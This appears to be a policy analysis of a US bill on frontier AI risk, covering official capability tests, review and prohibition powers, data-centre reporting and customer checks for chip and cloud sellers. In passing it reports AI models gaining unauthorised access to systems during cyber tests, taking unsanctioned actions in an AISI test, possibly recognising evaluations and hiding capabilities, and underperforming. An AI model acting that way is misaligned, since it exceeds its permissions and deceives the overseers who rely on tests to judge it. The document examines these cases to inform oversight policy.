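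An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, describes a test in which Anthropic compared the model with human specialists at designing RNA sequences. The specialists had two to three hours, and the model had up to a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the specialists had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and suspected that Mythos 5.1 could have scored higher with a larger budget. They agreed that it probably does not meet CB-2. But they objected that the judgement may have rested on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had brought in outsiders for other risks.

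A company that wants to find problems can still miss them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) reports that it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff discovered in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer in that position could easily have sent the Office an incomplete summary in good faith. The bill requires developers to submit the test's results but does not mention the transcripts behind them.

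The model may also distort the results if it can tell that it is being tested. It could favour its own release by hiding capabilities or by behaving more carefully than usual, which would make its safeguards look stronger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may be better at acting covertly. In a more benign case, a copy of Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse still refused or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this had little effect on its conclusions.

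A standard test also becomes less useful over time, because once developers know the questions, the answers can end up in training data, intentionally or not. Anthropic used unpublished genetic sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics in some of its tests to avoid this. The Office could change its questions regularly, but developers who run the test themselves must still be given the new ones. The problem is worse for nuclear weapons, because the best questions may be classified and a developer might have nobody cleared to read them.

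The government could solve this by running the model itself, but the bill gives the Office no express right to do so. It does require a developer to hand over "such additional materials as the Under Secretary considers necessary" for a review. A court might well decide that model weights are materials, especially as the test must be capable of assessing them. A live connection to the model with its safeguards off is harder to describe as a material. The later Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids this dispute because, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, it would require developers to supply data, weights, architecture and the system's interface or implementation.

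The Under Secretary might not have needed such a clause. The bill requires the developer to conduct the evaluation, but it doesn't require the developer's own employees to do all the work. The Under Secretary could design the test so that outside specialists must carry out the most sensitive parts on the developer's machines. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their methods in advance. A company could still argue that requiring outside specialists exceeded the Under Secretary's power to design a test.

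### The dispute over loss of control

The test covers only five risks, so it leaves out much of the testing MIRI had requested for harm caused by a model's own behaviour. MIRI argued in its letter that such harm could occur even when the user is well informed and well intentioned.

The bill's supporters described its scope differently. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that the bill would safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* described the bill more narrowly, as addressing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The sponsors said that it dealt "exclusively" with those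 threats, and wrote mainly about misuse by adversaries and terrorists.

ARI's description is true of some misalignment, but it overstates what the bill covers. As with red-teaming, the test is limited by the kind of harm, not by who intends it, so a cyberattack that nobody ordered arguably counts. But the test compares the model with what "a person" can do without it, which makes little sense when no person is behind the attack. Manipulating the developer's staff or quietly sabotaging research would fall outside the test unless it led to one of the five threats. The Office could examine such behaviour only in its studies of unforeseen risks.

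A 2026 AISI cyber test illustrates MIRI's concern. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so this is not the rate to expect when ordinary customers use the model. But a capability test that recorded only whether the model retrieved the data would have measured its skill without showing whether it stayed where it was supposed to.

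The sponsors still had good reasons to keep the scope narrow. The government employs people who understand weapons, and they can, at least in principle, measure whether a model helps someone build one. MIRI conceded in its letter that testing for autonomy is much harder, because testers must find the full range of what a model can do, and nobody yet knew how to tell when they had succeeded. An official who blocks a product worth billions of dollars needs a measure that will survive the company's legal challenge. A short list of weapons also kept the Office out of arguments about bias and political speech, which probably mattered to a bipartisan group of senators.

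That case was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 assesses whether a misaligned model could do serious damage in a high-stakes setting, and rates the risk "low". The science behind such assessments is still immature, but under the bill the Under Secretary could not require one as part of the test, even from a company that had already written it. The Under Secretary could test for some misaligned behavior without new legislation by having the cyber part of the test record how often a model attacks systems that nobody told it to attack. Congress would have to authorize tests for manipulation or sabotage.

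## Notice, review and the power to prohibit release

After finishing the official test, a developer would have had to send its findings to the Under Secretary, with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. Sections 5(d) and 5(e) of the Senate text set out what could happen next.

### One model's path

Suppose the bill had become law and its regulations were in force by early 2026. A fictional company, Larkspur, wants to release a covered model called Heron, and nearly everything goes badly for the company. Where the bill sets a time limit, the table uses the last permitted day.

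| Date | Step | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2026 | Larkspur finishes the official test | Before deployment |
| 2 March | Larkspur sends its notice and findings | None |
| 20 March | The Under Secretary accepts the notice | None |
| 17 June | The Under Secretary finishes the review | 90 days from acceptance |
| 22 June | The Under Secretary sends Larkspur the result and prohibits release | 5 days after the review |
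| 24 July | Larkspur adds safeguards and requests a rereview | None |
| 21 October | The Under Secretary finishes the rereview and still finds too much risk | 90 days from receiving the request |
| 26 October | The Under Secretary sends Larkspur the result | 5 days after the rereview |
| 30 October | Larkspur appeals to the Secretary of Commerce | None |
| 28 January 2027 | The Secretary confirms or changes the decision | 90 days |

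Larkspur gets its final answer 332 days after sending the notice. The bill doesn't require a company to ask for a rereview before appealing, so Larkspur could have appealed on 26 June and had the Secretary's decision by 24 September. The bill also doesn't seem to forbid asking for a rereview and appealing at the same time.

Few models would go through this process. The Under Secretary "may" review a model after receiving a notice, but only has to when a developer requests a rereview. If Heron's results looked harmless, Larkspur might hear nothing, since the bill requires a letter about the result of a review but not about a decision to skip one. Choosing cases makes sense for a small office, but Larkspur couldn't tell whether officials were satisfied or hadn't read the notice.

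Besides scoring the test results, the Under Secretary must check that the developer has complied with the rest of the Act, but a breach alone is not grounds for prohibiting release. If Larkspur had neglected the security of Heron's weights, the Under Secretary could fine the developer, but could block Heron's release only by finding that the neglect left a CBRN or cyber risk to national security.

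The Under Secretary must explain a prohibition and provide whatever technical feedback they think appropriate. If the developer changes the model, its rereview gets priority over other reviews, which helps a company that has already lost several months. However, the Under Secretary also decides whether the changes are good enough. Appeals go to the Secretary, who can change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate" and doesn't have to apply the rubrics or give reasons. Only a developer can appeal, so the National Security Agency would have no formal way to challenge the clearance of a model it thought was dangerous.

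The Under Secretary may prohibit a model only if the developer receives notice of the adverse finding within five days of the end of the review, so notice on the sixth day would probably come too late. Missing the 90-day limit on the review has no such consequence. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court let the Labor Department pursue misspent grant money even though it had missed a 120-day deadline, because Congress had not made that power expire with the deadline. On that reasoning, a prohibition after a 100-day review would probably stand.

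### Releasing while the Office decides

The 90 days start when the Under Secretary accepts the notice. The bill sets no deadline for accepting it and lists no grounds for refusing it. Officials should be able to wait for a complete file before the 90 days start, but an overworked Under Secretary could hold Heron's notice for months by repeatedly asking for more documents.

Nothing in the bill expressly stops Larkspur from releasing Heron while it waits, which would limit the harm to the company. Section 8(d) requires the test and the notice, but section 9(a) bars the deployment only of a model "that has been prohibited". A company could apparently send its notice on Monday and release its model on Tuesday without breaking any rule.

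A court might infer a duty to wait from the heading "Pre-Deployment review" and the phrase "seeking to deploy". But that would be a bold reading, because deploying a prohibited model can lead to prison and courts tend to read criminal provisions narrowly.

The Under Secretary could then be reviewing a model already on sale. A prohibition might still work against a chatbot, because the company provides access to it every day. But the company could argue that it had already deployed the model and was no longer "seeking" to do so.

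The Secretary of Commerce could fix this with the timing rules that section 8(e) allows, for example by requiring notice at least 95 days before release. That would leave time for a full review and the five-day letter, but only if the Under Secretary accepted the notice on the day it arrived. Counting the 95 days from acceptance would solve that problem but create a worse one for developers, because the Under Secretary could block a release indefinitely by never accepting the notice, without making a finding that the developer could appeal.

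The two gaps therefore need fixing together. For example, a notice could count as accepted after ten working days unless the Under Secretary had told the developer what was missing. But the timing rules are optional, and a Secretary who wanted light regulation could leave the gaps open.

### The "presumption of approval"

In their joint press release, posted by the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, the sponsors promised "a presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment". The phrase does not appear in the bill. It describes the default fairly, and even slightly understates it, because developers don't need approval. Release is lawful unless the Under Secretary prohibits it.

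In law, though, a presumption usually also determines what an official should do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the reviewers can't tell whether Heron would help a novice grow a virus, which is quite likely given how inconclusive the laboratory trial with novices was. A real presumption would require the Under Secretary to allow Heron's release unless there was good evidence of danger.

The bill contains no such instruction. The Under Secretary must determine whether the developer "has sufficiently mitigated" the dangerous outputs, which seems closer to requiring the developer to prove its case. Two reasonable officials could reach opposite decisions on the same weak evidence. The Under Secretary can also allow a model's release after finding its risks insufficiently mitigated, because the bill says only that he or she "may" prohibit it.

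The default matters most when the Office is short of staff. Under the bill, companies could release models unreviewed during a backlog, so they would have no reason to complain about the delay. A licensing requirement would keep those models off the market, giving companies a strong reason to lobby Congress for more reviewers.

### From tiered licences to a single prohibition

The bill reverses the default in the 2024 framework by replacing licensing with a power to prohibit release. Under the framework, a developer would have needed a licence before releasing a frontier model, and the licence would have determined how widely it could share the model. A low-risk model might have qualified for open publication, while the regulator might have restricted a riskier one to limited public use or to vetted customers.

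This all-or-nothing choice is poorly suited to a model that is useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others. Suppose Heron is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Hospitals and banks could use it to repair their systems before criminals attacked them, and a regulator that could set tiers of access could license it for them alone. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to either prohibit Heron or let Larkspur choose the customers.

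Anthropic already makes this kind of distinction with Fable and Mythos, which would fit easily into two licence tiers. The bill doesn't specify whether prohibiting the underlying model would take both products off the market.

An Under Secretary could recover some of this flexibility by bargaining. The Under Secretary could hint in the technical feedback that a release to vetted customers would pass, and the developer could change its plan and request a rereview. The Under Secretary might also try to prohibit only one kind of release, such as publishing the weights, arguing that the power to prohibit all deployment includes the power to prohibit some of it. But section 9(a) refers to prohibited models and has no category for prohibited kinds of release, so a company could challenge a partial ban.

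The definition of deployment also makes a gradual release harder, because it covers any access outside the developer's custody, whether Larkspur gives Heron to twenty hospitals or to the whole public. Read literally, it might even cover a private red team that tests Heron remotely. Larkspur would then have to run the official test before outsiders could help find Heron's flaws.

Licensing would require officials to decide who could use every covered model, and a well-connected company might get a better tier than its rivals. IBM had opposed licensing outright, and dropping it probably made the bill easier for other companies to accept. But the sponsors could have kept the tiers without licences by letting the Under Secretary attach conditions to a release instead of prohibiting it.

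### The comparison with CFIUS

The sponsors described the bill's reviews as "similar to CFIUS", the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which gets its powers from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The bill's wording on timing closely follows that law, which also requires a review to end within a fixed number of days from "the date of the acceptance of written notice". The drafters seem to have copied the deadline but left out several of the powers that make it effective.

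| | CFIUS | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a notice | Committee must accept or comment within 10 working days if the parties agree that the law covers their deal | No deadline |
| Review | 45 days, then up to 45 more for an investigation, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances | 90 days |
| Final decision | President, within 15 days | Under Secretary, with notice within 5 days |
| Holding things still during a review | Committee can suspend the deal | No express power |
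| Conditions | Committee can negotiate or impose them | None mentioned |
| Deals or releases already completed | Committee can review them, and the President can order a sale | No express power |

The timelines are similar. A CFIUS case can take 105 days from acceptance, or 120 in extraordinary circumstances, compared with 95 for the Office. However, the bill would let an Under Secretary block an AI model, whereas only the President can block a foreign purchase. Leaving the decision to an Under Secretary would be quicker, but a company that disliked the result could pressure that official more easily than the President.

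The difference in powers is more important. CFIUS rarely has to ask the President to block a deal, partly because it can settle for conditions, such as keeping foreign managers away from sensitive data, and partly because companies often withdraw once they see it will object. It can also review past deals that nobody notified, and the Office would have had no similar power. In August 2020, Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to give up TikTok's American assets because of a purchase it had made in 2017. This power has limits, since ByteDance kept the assets for years after the order.

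The Office would probably have needed such powers more than CFIUS does. The government can order a foreign company to sell an American factory a year after buying it, but a developer can't get a model's weights back after publishing them.

### Published weights

Suppose Larkspur posts Heron's weights online on 3 March, the day after it sends its notice. If the Under Secretary prohibits the model on 22 June, the weights will have been publicly available for 111 days. Larkspur must take down its own copy, but every other copy will keep working. People who host unmodified copies aren't developers under the bill, so the prohibition doesn't apply to them.

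The missing waiting period is a much smaller problem for a hosted model, because the company can shut off access if the release is later prohibited. A Secretary who thought 90 days was too long to delay every release could require the wait only for published weights. The sponsors clearly considered open publication, since they mention it in the definition of deployment, but they applied the same procedure to it as to other forms of deployment.

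Open developers would object that such a rule gives closed companies a three-month advantage. They could also repeat IBM's argument that outside experts find dangers a single company misses. That is a good reason to let outsiders examine a model, but a weaker reason to publish it before anyone has checked it for weapons risks. If an outside expert finds a serious problem after publication, the developer can fix the next version but not the copies people already have.

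### Updates, incidents and new evidence

The bill has very few requirements for models already on the market. Beyond its progress reports, a developer doesn't have to tell the Office if its model has helped someone attack a power company, or if a new jailbreak defeats the safeguards it described in its findings. The developer also has no express duty to monitor how customers use the model, so it might never find out about the attack.

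Even if the Under Secretary learned of the danger from a newspaper, they would have trouble acting on it. A review can begin only after a developer sends a notice or requests a rereview, and a first review is supposed to end within 90 days of acceptance. If the Under Secretary cleared Heron in June and researchers showed in December that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the bill would provide no clear way to start a new review. The Attorney General can sue to enforce the Act's requirements, but Larkspur would not have violated any.

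A new version could reopen the question if it counted as a new model, but the bill doesn't say how much a developer must change a model before testing and notifying again. If every change counts, a company that adjusts its chatbot each week would have to send the Office 52 notices a year. But a company could get a cautious version through review and then loosen its safeguards if only newly trained models count, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The Under Secretary's regulations could probably set a sensible rule, for example by requiring a new notice whenever a developer weakens a safeguard it relied on in its findings.

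Prohibited models raise a similar problem. If Larkspur fine-tuned Heron slightly and called the result Heron 1.1, it could argue that the prohibition covered only the original. It would need to run the test and send a new notice, but the bill, read literally, would then let it release version 1.1 without waiting for an answer. A court would probably reject this argument if the changes were trivial.

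Bills introduced in 2026 would fill some of these gaps. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a June proposal that would require developers of advanced AI to report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a bipartisan group proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The FRONTIER Act's emergency suspension power would serve a similar purpose.

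These proposals and the Romney bill would work best together. An emergency power is of little use once a model's weights are published, so a regulator needs a way to stop a release beforehand. But no test before release will find every danger, so the regulator also needs emergency powers.

### Ninety days at the pace of 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and, seven weeks later, Claude Mythos 5.2. If both had been covered models and Anthropic had waited out a full 90-day review for each, Opus 5.5 would have reached customers 41 days after Mythos 5.2 was ready.

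That would be awkward for Anthropic, but it wouldn't reduce the number of models it released. If the Office could run reviews side by side, each model would come out up to three months late and the gap between them would stay at seven weeks. The harder problem would be the workload. The average number of models under review equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each review takes:

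1 model every 49 days × 90 days ≈ 1.8 models

Five developers releasing at this pace would have about nine models under review at once. If all 50 of the Office's specially hired experts worked on reviews, each model would get five or six of them, and none would be left to update the test. The actual number of simultaneous reviews would have been lower in 2026, since most Claude models released that year were apparently below the compute threshold. The Under Secretary could also skip minor releases, which is probably the best argument for making reviews optional.

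A long wait is also a bigger drawback when competitors are close behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, and the bill would probably not cover many of those open models. A full review would take three months, so Larkspur might get Heron to market only a month before someone published an unreviewed model of similar ability. Blocking Heron altogether would give the public about four months before such a model appeared, which is worthwhile if officials use the time to prepare but close to pointless otherwise.

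For cyber risks, a 90-day hold could do harm as well as good, because it would delay people who use the model to find and repair software flaws along with attackers who would exploit them. The 2024 framework's tiers would have avoided this problem.

But thorough testing takes time. An Under Secretary could barely complete the practical part of a trial like the one with novices in 90 days, and could not complete it in the shorter periods senators proposed in 2026.

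### Warner's bills

On 21 July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act as part of the package described in his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* lists the bill as S. 5061 and shows that it went to the Commerce Committee, as Romney's bill had.

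Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a provider would have to give the National Security Agency's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Access would include the weights and the software needed to run the model, so the agency could test it without relying on the company's results. Romney's bill is unclear about whether the Under Secretary could demand the weights.

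Warner's definition of a frontier model has no compute threshold. It covers a model that is very good at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or that someone could modify to become so. This could include dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which a threshold at that level would miss. The definition is also vague, and an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would have to develop technical evaluations to determine which capabilities count.

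The bill requires providers to hand over the model but largely leaves it to the agency to decide what to do with it, so Curi's (2026) description of the proposal as mandatory government testing, in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, is slightly too strong. More importantly, the access provisions give the agency no power to refuse a release, so a provider that complies can release the model on day 22 even if the agency's testers are seriously alarmed by it. A provider that doesn't hand over the model has seven days to withdraw it and give the agency access, or it faces fines of at least $100,000 a day.

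The 21 days would give defenders time to prepare. The bill would set up a secure test environment where companies that run critical infrastructure could try a new model against their own systems before its public release. The agency would also share voluntary security guidance with developers. This is a sensible plan for cyberattacks, where a warning gives people a chance to repair their software. It would help much less against a biological weapon, because there may be nothing to repair. Warner's bill also provides for a public database of AI incidents, with voluntary reporting.

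Warner later sponsored a second measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. It would lengthen the period to 45 days and give the role to a board in the Commerce Department, which brings it somewhat closer to Romney's design. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Warner promised to continue, although he expected Congress to be away until after the November election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

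The objection is poor evidence of how senators would have voted, because a single senator can object. But Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which most bills of this kind must pass through, and he was negotiating his own bill.

### The talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune

Cruz had spent the summer working on a bipartisan bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reports that they were debating a "duty of care", under which developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and the Secretary of Commerce could ask them for proof. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and planned to override state AI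 laws.

A duty of care would avoid some of the timing problems in Romney's bill. It would apply continuously, so the Secretary could ask questions a year after release, and developers would file no notice that an official could delay accepting. But because the duty would be to take "reasonable" care, a developer wouldn't know for certain what the law required until an official or a court had judged its conduct, perhaps after the harm had happened. With a standard test, despite its faults, companies would at least know beforehand what they had to do.

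The power to block would revive the central idea of Romney's bill in the Senate, this time with support from the Republican who ran the committee. Anthropic had moved in the same direction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a company proposal that would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By late 2026, the disagreement was more about when the federal government could stop a release, and what would happen to state laws, than about whether it should ever be able to do so.

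That was still enough to stall the talks. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. In October the committee's top Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), which suggests that the two parties were still some way from agreement.

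### The White House accord

The administration preferred voluntary arrangements throughout. Mollenkamp noted in her account of the Great American AI Act that Trump had signed an executive order days earlier to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk.

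The companies agreed to maintain "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and to set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

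The accord could reach further than Romney's bill in one respect, because a company's internal controls operate all year and can cover models it never releases, including the kind that escaped at OpenAI. An auditor who returns regularly might also notice problems that a single review before release would miss.

The accord has no equivalent of the Under Secretary's power to prohibit release. If an auditor reported that Heron could help someone build a weapon, the report would go to a committee of Larkspur's directors, who answer to shareholders. The directors could release the model anyway, and the government would have no remedy under the accord. The signatories did write, however, that it might make sense to put the steps into law over time. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the way to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

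## Duties on chip sellers, cloud providers and data centres

The bill also places duties on companies that supply computing power, even if they never build a model. Owners of very large data centres would have to report those facilities to the Under Secretary. Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would have to follow know-your-customer rules, which require them to identify their foreign customers.

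The argument for regulating hardware is that it is easier to observe than software. Anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them, but training a frontier model takes "tremendous computing resources", according to the senators' 2024 framework. Only a few companies can make the chips needed, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 of these chips, with its cooling and networking, uses roughly 140 megawatts, as much as the homes in a fair-sized city.

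A cloud company can also calculate the most computing a customer's training run could use without looking at the customer's data. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days and each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second, the run can't exceed 2.6 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the bill's threshold for models.

The Office would have needed this kind of information because the sponsors dropped the requirement to give notice before training. A new data centre might have been its first sign that a company was preparing to train a covered model.

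### Which data centres count

The U.S. Senate text defines a covered data centre as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations a second. At full speed, such a data centre would reach the threshold for a covered model in under two weeks:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At the 40% of full speed assumed earlier, it would take 29 days.

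If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the data centre needs 100,000 chips to qualify. With newer chips it needs fewer, and the count again depends on the number format. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for its B200 chip.

| How the owner counts operations | Operations a second per chip | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,400 |
| 8-bit numbers | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,200 |
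| 4-bit numbers | 9 × 10^15 | 11,100 |
| 4-bit numbers, with sparsity | 18 × 10^15 | 5,600 |

Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often count the skipped operations in their advertised speeds. The bill doesn't specify which row to use, but "theoretical maximum" arguably means the last one. Under that reading, the bill would cover far smaller data centres than the sponsors probably intended.

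The Commerce Department had already dealt with part of this problem in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), published three months before Romney introduced the bill. The department counted operations "without sparsity" and treated a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The bill's sponsors did not adopt either clarification.

The bill's wording on networks is also looser than that of Biden's executive order. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. The order therefore covered only machines with links of more than 100 gigabits a second. The bill covers machines in one place "including those connected" at that speed, so it doesn't make the speed a requirement.

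Read literally, the definition could cover a bitcoin mine. A modern mining machine makes about 200 trillion guesses a second, and each guess takes roughly a thousand integer additions. About 500 machines would therefore reach 10^20 operations a second, though they can't train a model. Moving a few words in the definition would have excluded such mines, which the sponsors clearly didn't intend to cover. Their release from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan refers to data centres "that train the most advanced AI models".

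The definition is too narrow in another way, because the machines must be "physically co-located". A company could train one model across two linked sites, each with 60% of the capacity that triggers reporting, and report neither. Commerce's proposal left out this requirement, although it raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second. A smaller data centre can also train a covered model by running for longer.

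The bill provides no way to update these provisions. The Secretary's recommendations to Congress every two years concern only the definition of a covered model.

### What the owners report

The report needs to contain only the data centre's location and its owner's name. Biden's order had also required the total computing power of each cluster.

The owner's name may not reveal who uses a data centre, because AI companies rent many of the ones they use. In Abilene, Texas, a joint venture involving the builder Crusoe owns the buildings at one site, and Oracle rents them from it to provide computing to OpenAI. It isn't obvious whether the bill's "owner" is the company that owns the buildings or the one that owns the machines. The report wouldn't have to mention OpenAI in either case.

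The Office could fill in some of the gaps from public information or by asking the owner, but the section does not expressly require the owner to answer. The report would have been much more useful, with little extra work for the owner, if it also had to name the main users and give the number and type of chips.

### Which chips count

The bill identifies chips by the codes in the Commerce Department's export-control list, which sorts sensitive products into categories:

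- 3A090 covers advanced AI processors and, since December 2024, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data.
- 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such processors.
- 3A001 is a much older and broader category of electronics. Its integrated circuits include radiation-resistant chips for satellites and fast converters between analogue and digital signals.
- 4A003 covers high-performance computers, using a measure of speed that predates the AI controls.

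For AI processors, Commerce calculates a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations a second × number of bits in each operation

A chip with a score of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090, as do some less powerful chips that have enough performance for their size. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. It performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but each uses half as many bits, so the score stays the same. Commerce also leaves sparsity out of the score. The drafters could have avoided the confusion over data centres by using this score for them too.

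The bill uses existing codes, so the Office would not have to write its own list. What the bill covers would probably change whenever Commerce updated the codes, although a court could decide that Congress meant the versions in force at enactment.

### Know-your-customer rules

The Under Secretary's standards would apply to chip sellers and cloud companies "when transacting with foreign persons". At a minimum, a company would have to collect:

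- the customer's name
- the customer's internet address, where there is one
- the place where the customer will use the product
- information on beneficial ownership, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the customer

The standards must also cover how companies keep these records, protect customers' privacy, and identify and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. Companies would report to the Under Secretary on how they follow the standards.

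These rules have no size threshold. The senators' 2024 framework proposed vetting and reports for sellers and renters of "a large amount of computing hardware", but the bill dropped the word "large". A cloud company would have to collect the same minimum information from a student in Kenya who rents a small server for a website as from a company that rents 50,000 AI chips. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that the export controls covered its RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, so a shop that posted one to a customer in Canada would have to follow the bill's rules too.

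It would make more sense to take basic details from small customers and investigate the ownership only of those who buy or rent a meaningful number of AI chips. A customer could still get around this threshold by splitting a large order among several companies, and sellers without ownership information would be less likely to notice that the same people were behind them all.

The definition of a foreign person leaves a larger gap. Any company organised under American law counts as a "United States person", regardless of who owns it. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Delaware and rent chips through it, and these rules would not require the cloud provider to ask about the subsidiary's owner.

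The rules also don't require a company to refuse any customer. If a cloud provider reported a suspicious customer, the Under Secretary would have no express power to stop the sale, though export or sanctions laws might prohibit it. The bill doesn't keep the Biden order's requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs. They would have to report such a run only if the Under Secretary treated it as a national security risk.

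### The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The cloud rules date back to 19 January 2021, when Trump, on his last full day in office, ordered Commerce to propose identity checks for cloud companies' foreign customers. The checks were mainly meant to catch hackers who rent American servers for an attack and then quickly move to others. Biden's AI order added the reports on training runs. Commerce combined the two in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

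That history explains why the rules cover small customers. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a size threshold would exempt the people the rules are meant to catch. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so checking every small account adds almost nothing to the oversight of frontier models. The Romney bill addresses both cyberattacks and frontier models, but it requires checks on all customers, however small.

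Commerce had worked out several details that the bill leaves to the Under Secretary. Cloud companies would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from all their customers, then verify the identity of the foreign ones. A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control of a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Companies would have to check foreign beneficial owners even when the account belonged to an American business, such as a foreign company's Delaware subsidiary. They would also have to make their foreign resellers run the same checks.

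The main objections appeared in 21 comments that Commerce received on an earlier notice in 2021. Most commenters worried about the cost, and some thought the checks would fail because skilled hackers know how to get around them. Others raised concerns about European privacy law. Commerce responded by letting each company design its own programme around the minimum requirements and by offering exemptions to companies with good security practices. It also decided against collecting national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome.

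The privacy objection applies to the bill too. A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would have to hand over personal information under a rule aimed at foreigners. The bill's privacy protections would limit what companies could do with that information, but a large store of identity records would still be a target for thieves.

i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group for internet companies, proposed that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they train. This would be cheap, and a provider often can't see what a customer is computing. But a customer with something to hide would simply lie. A provider could catch the most obvious lies by multiplying the number of rented chips by their speed and the length of the rental.

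Commerce apparently never finished the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Trump revoked the Biden order, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. But the identity checks were also based on an order Trump issued in 2021, so Commerce might still be able to revive them.

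### The September 2024 proposal on models and clusters

Commerce's second proposal would require developers and the owners of large computing clusters to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters above 10^20 operations a second, including any they planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send them questions about security, ownership of the model weights and red-teaming results, and they would have 30 days to answer.

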